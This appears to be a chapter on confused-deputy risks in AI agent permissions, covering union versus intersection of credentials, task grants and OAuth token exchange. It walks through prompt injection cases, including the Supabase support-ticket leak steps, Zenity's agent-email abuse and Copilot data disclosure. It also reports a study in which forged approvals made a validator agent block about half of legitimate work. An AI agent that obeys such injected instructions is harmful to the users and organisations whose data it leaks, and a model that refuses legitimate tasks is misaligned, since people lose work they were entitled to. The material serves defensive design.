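4. It calls the payment service with the finance agent's credential.

The caller's credential is still needed, but only to establish who is asking. At step 3, the software must check the actual approval record, because anyone can write "the manager has approved this" in a message.

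Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* shows what can happen without such a check. Copilot Studio lets one agent call another in the same environment. In Zenity's demonstration, a customer support agent had a tool for sending email from its owner's mailbox. An attacker with access to the environment connected a malicious agent to the support agent and used it to send email from the company's address. The setting that allowed this was on by default in new agents, and the owner could not see in Copilot Studio which agents had connected.

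Zenity, which sells a product for monitoring agents, advises that sensitive tools should not run on their owner's credentials. But Zenity acknowledges that its own example needs the owner's credentials, because customers should receive mail from the support address and not from whichever employee is using the agent. An entry check would have let the owner keep that arrangement and specify which agents could use it. Such a check is needed even more when a maker publishes an agent without requiring users to log in, because anyone with the link can then use the maker's permissions.

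However, checking the incoming request does not stop the hidden instruction. The request for a summary is legitimate, so it passes the check. After accepting a request, passwd runs fixed code, but the finance agent gives the request to a model, which may open the invoice and then try to read payroll. To prevent the model from reading payroll, the software must also compare each of the model's tool calls with the operation it accepted.

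### A worked case: external IDs at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, deals with a version of this problem that involves no language models. Its customers often let other companies work inside their accounts. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* uses the example of a fictional firm, Example Corp, that monitors its customers' spending.

A customer creates a *role*, a set of permissions that an approved party can take on temporarily. The role's *trust policy* lists who may do so, in this case Example Corp. Example Corp requests temporary credentials by giving AWS the role's identifier, so the customer never has to share a long-term key. The attack goes as follows:

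1. The first customer gives Example Corp the identifier of its role.
2. A second customer learns or guesses this identifier, which is not secret, and gives it to Example Corp as if it were its own.
3. The second customer asks Example Corp to examine "its" account.
4. Example Corp requests credentials for the role. AWS confirms that the request comes from Example Corp and issues them.
5. Example Corp uses the credentials to open the first customer's account on behalf of the second.

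Example Corp authenticated correctly, and the first customer wanted it to have access. But AWS had no information about which customer the request was for. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) explains that the provider needs a way to prove to the role's owner which customer it is acting for.

The solution is an *external ID*. Example Corp assigns a different one to each customer, say 12345 to the first and 67890 to the second. The first customer adds a condition to its trust policy that requires 12345. If the second customer submits the first customer's role identifier, Example Corp's software sends 67890 with the request to AWS, because it is acting for the second customer. AWS refuses the request because 67890 doesn't match the ID in the trust policy.

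The external ID does not need to be secret, and AWS displays it to anyone with permission to view the role. The second customer might know the number 12345 but cannot make Example Corp send it. Example Corp must assign the IDs itself, since a customer who could choose one might choose somebody else's. AWS also advises providers to try to assume each new role without the correct ID. If this works, the customer has forgotten the condition, and the provider should not store the role until the customer adds it.

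An agent's operator can use the same method, as long as ordinary software sets the ID from the caller's authenticated session. If the model set it, a message claiming to come from customer 12345 might be enough to change it. The external ID only distinguishes between customers, so the role's permissions still determine what Example Corp can do in an account once AWS accepts the request.

AWS's own services can become confused deputies too. CloudTrail, which records activity in an account, can write its logs to a storage area in another account. If the storage owner lets CloudTrail write there without conditions, a stranger who knows the storage area's name can have CloudTrail write logs to it, much as Hardy's user made the compiler write to the billing file. AWS therefore has its services include in each request the account they are acting for, and recommends that storage owners accept only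 requests made for accounts they expect.

### Why a model's judgement is a weak check

An operator might leave out the entry check and instead tell the finance agent's model to discuss payroll only with personnel staff. The model would then have to infer who is asking, and whether anyone has approved the request, from text an attacker may have written.

Researchers at the security company Tenable found that a simple prompt injection could make a Copilot Studio agent violate its core instruction and disclose several customers' records, including credit card details. In another set of attacks, Microsoft 365 Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Copilot was using the employee's permissions in that case, so the result is evidence about the model's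 judgement, not about target mode.

A model can also be too suspicious. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how forged claims of authority affect a chain of four agents. A Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, which retrieved a document and summarised it. A Validator decided whether to approve the task, and an Executor carried it out on a database of 1,000 email headers from the energy company Enron. The Researcher and the Validator both used Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The researchers had labelled 36 tasks safe and 24 unsafe, and they ran all 60 three times in each condition.

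In one attack, the retrieved document contained a false statement that somebody had already approved the task, with a confidence score and a claimed source for the approval. In the other, the researchers replaced the Validator with hostile code that approved everything. They ran both attacks with and without two checks in the Executor's code. One check required a signed token for the specific task, and the other compared the action and the data it would touch with a written policy.

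| Attack | Code checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |
| Validator replaced by hostile code | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced by hostile code | On | 0% | 0% |

The false approvals never got an unsafe task through, but they made the Validator reject about half of the legitimate work. Anyone able to plant such a document could disrupt the system without gaining access to anything. Safin and colleagues put the fall from 59.3% to 49.1% down to variation in the model's judgement. It isn't evidence that the code checks helped, because they can only block tasks the Validator has approved.

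The researchers then used a separate call to the same model to remove claims of prior approval from the summary before the Validator read it. With the code checks still on, the share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. But the share of unsafe tasks the Validator approved rose from zero to 4.2%, and only the code checks kept the Executor from carrying them out. Safin and colleagues suggest that the obvious forgery had made the Validator more likely to reject any task, and that once it was removed, the Validator had to judge tasks on their merits.

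The replacement code approved every task by design, so the 100% figure in the table is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could deceive a model. The figure does show that an Executor with no check of its own will carry out whatever the Validator approves. In a further test, the attacker also held the key for signing tokens. The signature check alone then stopped nothing, because a valid signature shows who issued an approval but not whether they were entitled to issue it. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe task.

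These results come from one model, one chain of agents and a forgery that was easy to notice. The policy in the main runs blocked every unsafe task, but it repeated the researchers' own labels for the tasks, so those runs tested only whether the policy was enforced. The researchers repeated the attacks with a separate handwritten policy that did not use the labels. It also let no unsafe task through, although the same group had written it. Neither policy depended on who was asking. A full entry check would also use the caller's identity, so the finance agent could accept a payment request from one caller and refuse it from another.

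### Supabase and the key that skipped the rules

In 2025, the research team General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a coding agent connected to Supabase, a database hosting service. Supabase customers can use *row-level security*, rules that determine which rows of a table each database role may read or change. The agent connected through a role called service_role, which is exempt from these rules.

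The security company Pomerium describes what each party could access. A customer using the public support form could only create tickets and messages of their own. A human support worker could read tickets and reply to them, but could not open sensitive tables. The coding agent, Cursor, could run any database command on any table.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, reproduces the main steps:

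1. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions addressed to the coding agent.
2. A developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket and follows the instructions, which tell it to open a private table of access tokens for other services.
4. It adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

The support worker's role would have given the agent enough access for the developer's request. With that role, the agent would have failed at step 3 even if it had followed the same instructions. The attack therefore depended on the access the operator had configured for the agent as well as on target mode. It also differs from the condition in Siu and colleagues' definition, because the developer who made the request may well have been entitled to read the tokens, while the ticket's author was not.

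Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported a leak of this kind, so the case is a demonstration rather than a known theft. Supabase disputes the claim that its connection software bypasses row-level security, but acknowledges that the software ran with higher privileges in this case.

Supabase's engineers had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, tested these warnings on weaker models that are easier to mislead, and experimented with using other models to filter out dangerous content. The company reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

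A read-only connection would have prevented step 4, because the agent could not have written to the ticket, but the agent could still have read the tokens and revealed them another way. Supabase now advises developers to connect agents only to test databases or anonymised data, and to approve each tool call by hand, though it warns that people tire of this. It has also announced plans for access tokens restricted to particular tools and data, which would let a developer give an agent less than the full rights of service_role.

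## Combining the two: union, choice per call, and intersection

A developer who says an agent runs with "both" parties' credentials may mean any of three arrangements. Let C be the set of actions that resources allow the caller to take, and T the set they allow the target agent to take.

- In a union, an action succeeds if either party has permission for it, so the effective permissions are C ∪ T.
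- In an intersection, an action succeeds only if both parties have permission for it, so the effective permissions are C ∩ T.
- In choice per call, the agent keeps two separate credentials and uses one of them for each action. An action under the caller's credential must be in C, and an action under the target agent's credential must be in T.

In the invoice example, C contains reading invoices, reading support tickets and sending external mail. T contains reading invoices, reading payroll and issuing payments.

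| Attempted action | Reason for the attempt | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Both legitimate tasks | Accepted | Accepted |
| Issue a payment | Paying the approved invoice | Accepted | Refused |
| Read payroll | Hidden instruction | Accepted | Refused |
| Read support tickets | Hidden instruction | Accepted | Refused |
| Send external mail | Hidden instruction | Accepted | Refused |

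The union permits all five actions. The intersection permits only one. This blocks the hidden instruction, but it also stops the finance agent from paying an invoice that a manager has approved.

### Union

Under a union, the finance agent can read payroll with its own permission and mail the records out with the assistant's. A union therefore lets one misled agent carry out a leak that neither party's permissions would allow on their own.

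Hardy's compiler failed in the same way, because the operating system accepted any write that either source of authority allowed. An intersection would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing the statistics file, which required T, and the user's debugging file, which required C. An ordinary user presumably could not write in SYSX, and the license covered nothing outside it, so C ∩ T contained neither file.

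A system can also end up with a union that nobody chose, for example when a sub-agent inherits its parent's keys and adds some of its own.

### Choosing a credential for each call

Tymshare's hat switch was a choice per call, and it worked because a programmer decided in advance which authority each write should use. In an agent, the model could make that decision, for example through a tool argument that names the account. This would not help in the invoice example. A model that follows the hidden instruction will read payroll with the finance agent's account and send the mail with the assistant's, so the attacker gets everything a union would allow.

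The developer can instead fix the choice in the software around the model. For the finance agent, the assignments might look like this:

| Tool | Credential | Result for the clerk's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Caller's | Accepted |
| Issue payments | Finance agent's | Accepted |
| Read payroll | Caller's | Refused |
| Read support tickets | Finance agent's | Refused |
| Send external mail | Finance agent's | Refused |

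Both legitimate tasks now succeed, and every step of the hidden instruction fails. Callers can get payroll records through the finance agent only if they could read them anyway. Payments still need an entry check, because the payment service can check only the finance agent's account.

A table like this works only if each tool has a single purpose. Hardy's compiler used one operation, opening a file for writing, for both statistics and debugging output, so a rule about that operation could not have separated the two. A tool that runs arbitrary database commands has the same problem.

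Lecture slides from the University of Texas on the confused deputy describe a repair that ties each permission to its purpose. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler under an agreed number, such as 3. The compiler writes its debugging output to file 3 and never opens a file by a user-supplied name. If the launcher has only the user's permissions, it cannot open (SYSX)BILL when the user names it.

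### Intersection in Java

In the 1990s, web browsers ran Java programs from web pages alongside their own trusted libraries. These programs could not open files themselves, but they could call library procedures that had permission to. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes the protection that Netscape, Microsoft and Sun all adopted.

Java keeps a *call stack*, which has one entry, or *frame*, for each procedure that has started but not finished. The system knows who signed the code in each frame. Before a dangerous operation, such as opening a file, it examines the frames from newest to oldest:

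1. If local policy forbids this frame's code to use the resource, the system refuses the operation.
2. If the frame has explicitly enabled its privilege for the resource, the system permits the operation and stops looking.
3. If the frame has explicitly disabled that privilege, the system refuses.
4. Otherwise, it moves on to the next older frame.

If the search runs out of frames, Netscape's version refuses the operation, while Microsoft's and Sun's permit it. In those two versions, when no frame has enabled or disabled anything, an operation needs permission from every party on the stack. If F₁ is the oldest frame, Fₙ is the newest, and P(F) is the set of resources that policy lets frame F use, then:

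effective permissions = P(F₁) ∩ P(F₂) ∩ … ∩ P(Fₙ)

An untrusted program therefore gains nothing by calling a trusted library, unless the library uses the escape in step 2. Suppose the program asks the library to display text in a font whose file the program isn't allowed to read. The library calls enablePrivilege() and then opens the file. The search stops at the library's frame, so the program's lack of permission no longer matters. If Fₖ is the newest frame with the privilege enabled, only P(Fₖ) ∩ … ∩ P(Fₙ) counts. Untrusted code cannot use this escape, because step 1 refuses it first. The privilege ends when the library's procedure returns.

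Wallach and Felten compare the mechanism to setuid programs on Unix. Like passwd, the privileged code has to check what its caller asks it to do. If the library opened any file that the program described as a font, it would be a confused deputy again.

The finance agent could use a similar exception for payments. Every action would need both the caller's and the agent's permission, except in one payment routine that confirms the manager's approval and then uses the agent's permission alone. The routine would have to be fixed code, and the model could have no other way to bypass the check on the caller's permission.

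Stack inspection ignores some of the parties that influence an operation. A procedure that has returned no longer has a frame on the stack, even if its result determines which file the next procedure opens. In *Beyond Stack Inspection*, Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann note that earlier research had found the security model flawed, and propose one that also covers information flow. An agent that reads documents has this problem constantly. When it reads an invoice, for example, the supplier who wrote the invoice can influence what the agent does without being one of its callers, so an intersection of the callers' permissions ignores the supplier's permissions.

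### Joint, quoted and delegated requests

Wallach and Felten show that stack inspection gives the same answers as a procedure based on a formal logic of access control. In this logic, a *principal* is any party that can make or authorise a request, including a program or a cryptographic key. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that we can assume B supports whatever A says. Each resource r also has its own principal, so A ⇒ r means that A may use r.

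Two principals can make a joint request, written A ∧ B. The logic defines it as follows:

(A ∧ B) says s ≡ (A says s) ∧ (B says s)

A joint request has the permissions of a union, even though this conjunction resembles an intersection. If the assistant and the finance agent jointly ask for payroll, the request contains the finance agent's own statement, which is sufficient by itself. Conjunction restricts access only when the access rule names A ∧ B and neither party separately. Such a rule can give the two parties together access that neither has alone, like a safe that needs two keys.

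*Quotation* produces intersection. "A quoting B says s", written A | B says s, means that A says that B says s. Whenever one Java procedure calls another, the new frame receives the caller's authorisations in this form, so the list of names grows with each call. The system accepts F₁ | F₂ | … | Fₖ says Ok(r) only if every principal in the list speaks for r. The order of the names and any repetitions don't matter.

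A quotation does not prove that the quoted party said anything. The finance agent could claim to be acting for the finance director when it is working for the clerk, and an intersection based on that claim would use the director's permissions. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out the theory behind this logic, which also has a delegation operator, "B for A", meaning that B acts on A's behalf with authority that A has delegated. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues) describes a working system that checked credentials, including delegations, by such rules.

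Wallach and Felten also consider dishonest callers on other computers. In their design, the receiving computer treats everything that arrives as a quotation by the sending computer. Whatever the sender claims about other principals, it can get no more access than it has on its own authority. In the same way, an agent that lies about its user can escape the limit C but not the limit T.

### Red Hat's implementation

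Red Hat published a demonstration of intersection for AI agents in May 2026. The demonstration gives each user and each agent a list of departments, and a policy engine outside the agents finds the departments on both lists. The agents carry no tokens and check no permissions. An operator can deploy the same agent program twice, once for personnel documents and once for finance and engineering, by changing only the policy.

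In Red Hat's example, a user, Bob, belongs to Finance and Admin. He can open three of five documents: a financial report, the administrative policies and a public summary. He delegates to summarizer-tech, an agent with access to Finance and Engineering. They have only Finance in common, so the agent can open the financial report and the public summary but not the administrative policies.

Another agent, reviewer-general, has access to every department. It cannot open personnel documents for Bob, because he may not read them. But its own list removes nothing from his permissions, so the result is the same as in caller mode. An intersection helps against a misled agent only if the agent's own list is narrow.

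The policy engine refuses any request that does not name a user. If it checked such requests against the agent's list alone, an attacker who could remove the user's name from a request would gain all the agent's permissions. The refusal prevents this, but it also rules out scheduled work, which has no user.

Runlayer, which sells a gateway between agents and their tools, instead uses two modes, according to *Who's Driving?*, Inckot's slides about the product. The mode for agents that act for a user applies an intersection, while the mode for standalone agents applies only the agent's own policies, so scheduled work can run. The gateway then has to prevent an agent working for a user from presenting itself as standalone.

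### Why permissions shrink along a chain

Red Hat applies the rule to every party in a chain. If P₀ is the set of permissions of the originating user and P₁ to Pₙ are those of the agents, then:

P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ⊆ P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ₋₁

Adding an agent can remove permissions but cannot add any. An attacker who takes over the last agent therefore cannot use the chain to do anything an earlier party could not.

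The same property can make a chain useless. Suppose summarizer-tech passes part of Bob's task to reviewer-ops, a third agent in the demonstration, which has access to Engineering and Admin. Bob and reviewer-ops both have access to Admin, but summarizer-tech does not, so the three lists have no department in common. Reviewer-ops can therefore open only the public summary. If Bob had called it directly, it could also have opened the administrative policies.

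An agent in the middle of a chain therefore needs every permission that any later agent will use, even if it only passes messages on. As in caller mode, the finance agent can issue payments only if the company lets the clerk's assistant issue them too. Administrators who respond to refusals by widening each party's permissions will gradually bring the intersection closer to the union.

### Adding a limit for the task

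Standing permissions have to cover everything a party does, so even their intersection can be wider than one task requires. A *task grant* G adds a limit for the task:

effective permissions = C ∩ T ∩ G

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) define a task grant as a part of the user's authority that an agent receives under stated conditions. They distinguish it from an approval, in which a person confirms a sensitive operation or extends the grant.

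Suppose the company now permits the clerk's assistant to issue payments, so C ∩ T contains reading invoices and issuing payments. For the summary, G contains only reading this invoice, so a hidden instruction to pay a false invoice fails. For the payment, G contains reading this invoice and paying it once, for the approved amount.

DelegateGuard, the monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built, works with grants of this kind. Each one has seven parts:

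G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

The holder h is the agent that may use the grant, and p is the grant's purpose. L is a set of data labels, such as "confidential contract", O is a set of operations, and S is a set of destinations, called sinks. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether somebody has revoked the grant. The monitor runs outside the model and permits an action only if it fits every part of the grant.

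An agent can create a grant for a sub-agent only by narrowing its own. The new grant's purpose must fall within the parent's, its sets L, O and S must be subsets of the parent's, and its d must be smaller. Revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it, so a worker that resumes after the user cancels the job can do nothing.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The first agent may read, transform, transmit and delegate. It passes the formatting to a second agent, whose grant covers only transforming the text and transmitting it to the user. The contract contains a clause instructing the second agent to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address first. The monitor blocks this because the address is not in S. It would also block the first agent from creating a child grant that included the address.

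The researchers let agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exchange messages and retry after refusals. In 45 attacked workflows, data leaked 38 times without the monitor and nine times with it. The agents completed all 45 matching tasks that contained no attack. The nine leaks all came from code review, where the legitimate destination was a comment that outsiders could read. Because the model is small, these results are weak evidence of how often current large models would obey the same instructions, but the monitor's decisions do not depend on the model.

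A plain list of permitted tools did as well as DelegateGuard on some measures of leakage. In ten other cases, the list allowed an action that DelegateGuard refused. In five of these, a worker tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to use a permitted tool on the wrong data. In a separate test, a filter on outgoing content stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate transmissions.

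DelegateGuard relies on a trusted component outside the model to write the first grant, which the prototype does with templates. Mistakes in the grant can block legitimate work. In the researchers' test, a grant that lacked the "transmit" operation blocked every harmless transmission. The system does not address how to derive a correct grant from a user's free-text request.

### Forbidding combinations of actions

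A grant that lists permitted actions one by one cannot express that two of them are dangerous together. In caller mode, for instance, the finance agent could read support tickets and then send external mail, even though each action was acceptable only separately. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) adds prohibited combinations to the permissions passed along a chain.

In this design, a scope S consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and prohibited pairs of action types X. When an agent delegates, software outside the model combines the delegating agent's scope with that of the receiving agent's role:

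S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions intersect while prohibitions accumulate, so an agent can never remove a prohibition it received. The software keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited pair, such as reading data and sending it outside. It can also prohibit longer sequences, because an agent could avoid that rule by copying the data to a new file and sending it through an internal channel.

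Each resource also has a score for the damage its misuse could do, and each agent has a limit on its total. A sub-agent starts with the total its parent has already used. Muruaga proves from these rules that the set of resources a sub-agent can still reach, given its scope and remaining allowance, is never larger than its parent's. The set may stay the same size, so the theorem does not guarantee that delegation makes anything safer.

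A second theorem is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It holds if each such outcome needs at least one pair of action types that X prohibits, and if the system decides on actions one at a time. Whether the first condition is met depends on whoever writes X. Muruaga tested this with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attack cases, 544 of which aim to steal data. None of the 544 succeeded with the full list of pairs, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

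In another test, Muruaga used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, so success did not depend on deceiving the model. The defence reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain and the tool, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered records. Most of the reduction in those two groups came from a separate rule that compares each action with the declared task.

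These restrictions also stopped legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed for its user fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved actions that needed approval. Muruaga wrote the rules separately for each domain and corrected unworkable ones before the final runs, so an organisation with unfamiliar tasks might lose more. Muruaga also designed the attacks meant to get around the defence. One succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the history covers only a single session.

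A task may require a prohibited pair of actions, such as reading a customer's record and then writing to that customer. The design lifts the prohibition when the declared task explicitly authorises both types of action. During that task, the prohibition also no longer applies to an attack that uses the same two types of action.

### Tracing each permission to a person

Many companies already have detailed rules about who may open which documents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, show how to derive agents' permissions from those rules without rewriting them. Their system stores users, agents, folders and delegations as a graph, and answers each request by following the connections.

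An agent may view a folder only if both conditions hold: it has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs, and a person with permission to view the folder has authorised it, directly or through other agents. For example, Bob has permission to view an engineering folder and authorises an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in the engineering department, so it can view the folder. It loses access when the hour ends or somebody removes the session.

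Here the agent has no standing permissions of its own. The intersection consists of a person's permission, the delegation and the place where the agent is working. Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the system permits an agent to use a resource, there is a human u such that:

- u has permission for the resource under the original rules;
- a valid chain of delegations leads from u to the agent;
- the agent has an active session that covers the resource.

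The theorem guarantees that such a person exists, but not that they made the current request. Suppose Alice and Bob have both authorised the same agent, but only Alice may view a certain folder. While the agent is working for Bob in the right department, all three conditions hold because of Alice. The published rules check the agent and the folder but not the user behind the request, so Bob could obtain Alice's documents. An operator could prevent this by giving the agent a separate identity for each user.

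Ibrahim and Li tested the system's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. On the largest data set, which had about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, but the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without the agent rules because some checks were much slower than the rest. They did not test the system against attacks.

In their example, a planning agent uses one agent to read documents and another to change code. A design document contains an instruction to push the code to production. The reading agent cannot obey because it has no access to the code, but the planning agent may pass its summary to the coding agent, which has access. If the summary includes the instruction and the coding agent follows it, the system will find a valid chain of delegations and permit the push.

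### Misuse of a permission that both parties hold

Inckot's slides call intersection "The Confused-Deputy Kill Switch". This is largely correct under the formal definition from Siu and colleagues, which covers an agent using access that its user lacks. Such an attack cannot succeed as long as the system identifies the right user and applies the intersection to every action.

Many people also use the term for an agent that follows injected text, but the claim fails in that case. In the same slides, Inckot gives the example of a prompt injection that makes an agent leak data with an email tool it has permission to use. The user may have that permission too, in which case an intersection does not remove it.

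InjecAgent includes 510 attacks that do direct harm instead of stealing data. In Muruaga's results, 60.4% of them succeeded even with the full set of rules, because each needed only one action within the agent's scope. Stopping them would require checking the action's details, such as who receives a payment, and the design leaves such checks to other software.

The invoice example favoured intersection because the two parties shared only one permission. Suppose the company lets the finance agent send external mail so it can write to suppliers. C ∩ T now contains reading invoices and sending external mail. If the hidden instruction is to email out other suppliers' invoices, which show what the company pays them, both parties' permissions allow the agent to do so.

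A task grant for the summary would prevent this, since summarising an invoice does not require sending mail. But the clerk may also ask the agent to query a charge with the supplier, which does. Restricting the mail to the supplier's address would not help, because the supplier wrote the hidden instruction. The grant would also have to restrict reading to that invoice, which the supplier already has. Even then, the agent must not have other confidential text in its context when it writes the message.

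When the clerk selects an invoice on a screen, ordinary software can write such a narrow grant before any model reads the invoice. It cannot if she asks why the company's costs have risen, because nobody knows yet which records the answer will require. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may discover what it needs only after it has examined its first results. The grant for that task must either start wide enough for the agent to search or be extended as the agent works, and any decision to extend it has to come from something other than the text the agent has just read.

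## How tokens carry the user and the agent through a chain

A resource can apply both parties' permissions only if the credential it receives identifies both, in this case the clerk and the finance agent. An OAuth extension lets an access token do this, but the resource still needs a rule for how to use the two identities.

### What an access token contains

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a list of named fields, called *claims*, with a digital signature from the server that issued it. Anyone who changes a claim invalidates the signature. When the clerk logs in and opens her assistant, the company's authorization server might issue a token with these claims:

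```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "assistant",
  "scope": "invoices:read tickets:read mail:send",
  "exp": 1791376200
}
```

The issuer, "iss", is the authorization server. The subject, "sub", is the party whose access the token represents. The audience, "aud", is the service that should accept the token. Any other service should reject it, even if the signature is genuine. The scope lists the permitted operations. The expiry time, "exp", is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 12:30 UTC on 7 October 2026.

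The assistant needs a new token for the finance agent. It should not forward the existing one, because the finance agent is not that token's audience and does not need to read tickets or send mail.

### Token exchange, step by step

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program trades one token for another. Their document, also known as RFC 8693, is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols. To obtain a token for the finance agent, the assistant sends the authorization server a request like this:

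| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | token exchange | The type of request |
| subject_token | The clerk's token | The party on whose behalf the assistant is asking |
| actor_token | The assistant's own token | The party that will act |
| audience | finance-agent | The service where the assistant will use the new token |
| scope | invoices:read | The operations it wants |

The exchange then continues as follows:

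1. The authorization server authenticates the assistant.
2. It validates both tokens and applies its own policy on who may act for whom.
3. It issues a new token for the finance agent, possibly with a narrower scope than the assistant requested.
4. The assistant sends the new token to the finance agent along with the task.
5. The finance agent makes an exchange of its own. It presents the token it has just received as the subject token and its own token as the actor token, and gives the invoice database as the audience.
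6. The finance agent calls the database with the resulting token.

The standard lets a server skip step 1, but then anyone who stole a token could trade it for others. A program can also request several audiences and scopes at once, which asks for every scope at every one of those services. An agent that has to read invoices and send mail should therefore request a separate token for each task.

### Impersonation and delegation

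In what Jones and colleagues call *impersonation*, the new token names only the clerk, so the resource cannot distinguish the finance agent from her wherever the token is valid. Under *delegation*, the token names the clerk as its subject and the finance agent as its *actor*, the party that acts for her. The "act" claim holds the actor's name.

A request without an actor token can only lead to impersonation. Including one makes delegation possible but does not guarantee it, because the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both the user and the agent. Developers who rely on the agent's name need to check the tokens their server issues.

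Another claim, "may_act", names a party that is allowed to act for the subject. If the clerk's token contained a "may_act" claim for her assistant, the authorization server could refuse an exchange by any other agent. The server has to include the agent's name when it issues the token, which is difficult if a model chooses its helpers while it works.

Token exchange was not designed specifically for AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with credentials for AI agents. These would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent is acting for, and what that person has permitted.

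In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) reported that services often could not distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. The paper recommends replacing this impersonation with tokens that identify both the user and the agent. It also warns that agents that delegate to other agents need a way to narrow permissions at each step, a problem that much of the later drafting work addresses.

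### The clerk's request at two agents

Suppose the company uses delegation throughout. The finance agent receives this token from the assistant:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "finance-agent",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

When the finance agent exchanges it for a token that works at the invoice database, the authorization server can keep a record of the assistant by nesting one "act" claim inside another:

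```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "invoice-database",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. The server can also issue a flattened token, which names only the last agent:

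```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "invoice-database",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent" }
}
```

### What the resource can decide

The database can make the same access decision with either token. It can check that the authorization server issued the token for this database, that the token has not expired, and that its scope covers reading invoices. It can also check whether the clerk and the finance agent may read this invoice. With an impersonation token, it could not apply any rule about the finance agent.

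The nested token also names the assistant, but the database must not use that name to decide whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues require a resource to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, and describe earlier actors as "informational only". The nested names record the request's history, which is useful mainly for logs.

If the company discovers that an attacker has taken over the assistant, it has to intervene before a request reaches the database. Under the standard, the database must not refuse a request on the grounds that the assistant appears further down the chain. The authorization server can refuse the assistant's exchanges, and the finance agent can reject any token in which the assistant is the current actor.

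A token that names two parties does not make a resource compute the intersection of their permissions. Suppose the finance agent follows the hidden instruction and asks for payroll records, with a token that names the clerk as subject and itself as actor. Suppose also that the authorization server has mistakenly included payroll in the scope. The result depends on what the payroll database checks:

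| Permissions checked | Result | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | Refused | Caller mode |
| The finance agent's | Accepted | Target mode |
| Both | Refused | Intersection |
| Only the token's scope | Accepted | Whatever the authorization server allowed |

The standard does not specify which of these applies and leaves the trust model to each organisation. At one point it describes delegation as a service using its own credentials with a note that it acts for a user, which suggests target mode. Elsewhere it describes the user as having delegated some of her rights, which suggests that her permissions set the limit.

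Under an intersection, the finance agent still could not pay the approved invoice with a token that names the clerk as the subject. It could instead use a token that names the agent as the subject and has no actor, and rely on its entry check to confirm the manager's approval.

### What the standard leaves open

Jones and colleagues allow an exchange to narrow a token's scope but do not require it. The new token can also last longer than the old one. In their example of delegation, the new token expires 59 minutes after the user's original token does. The exchange leaves the old token valid, and revoking the old token does not necessarily revoke the new one.

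The standard also doesn't define a way for each agent to confirm its part in the chain. The authorization server signs the whole token, but the nested claims have no signatures of their own. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up that reached the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026, argues that an attacker with several genuine tokens could use this gap to fabricate a chain.

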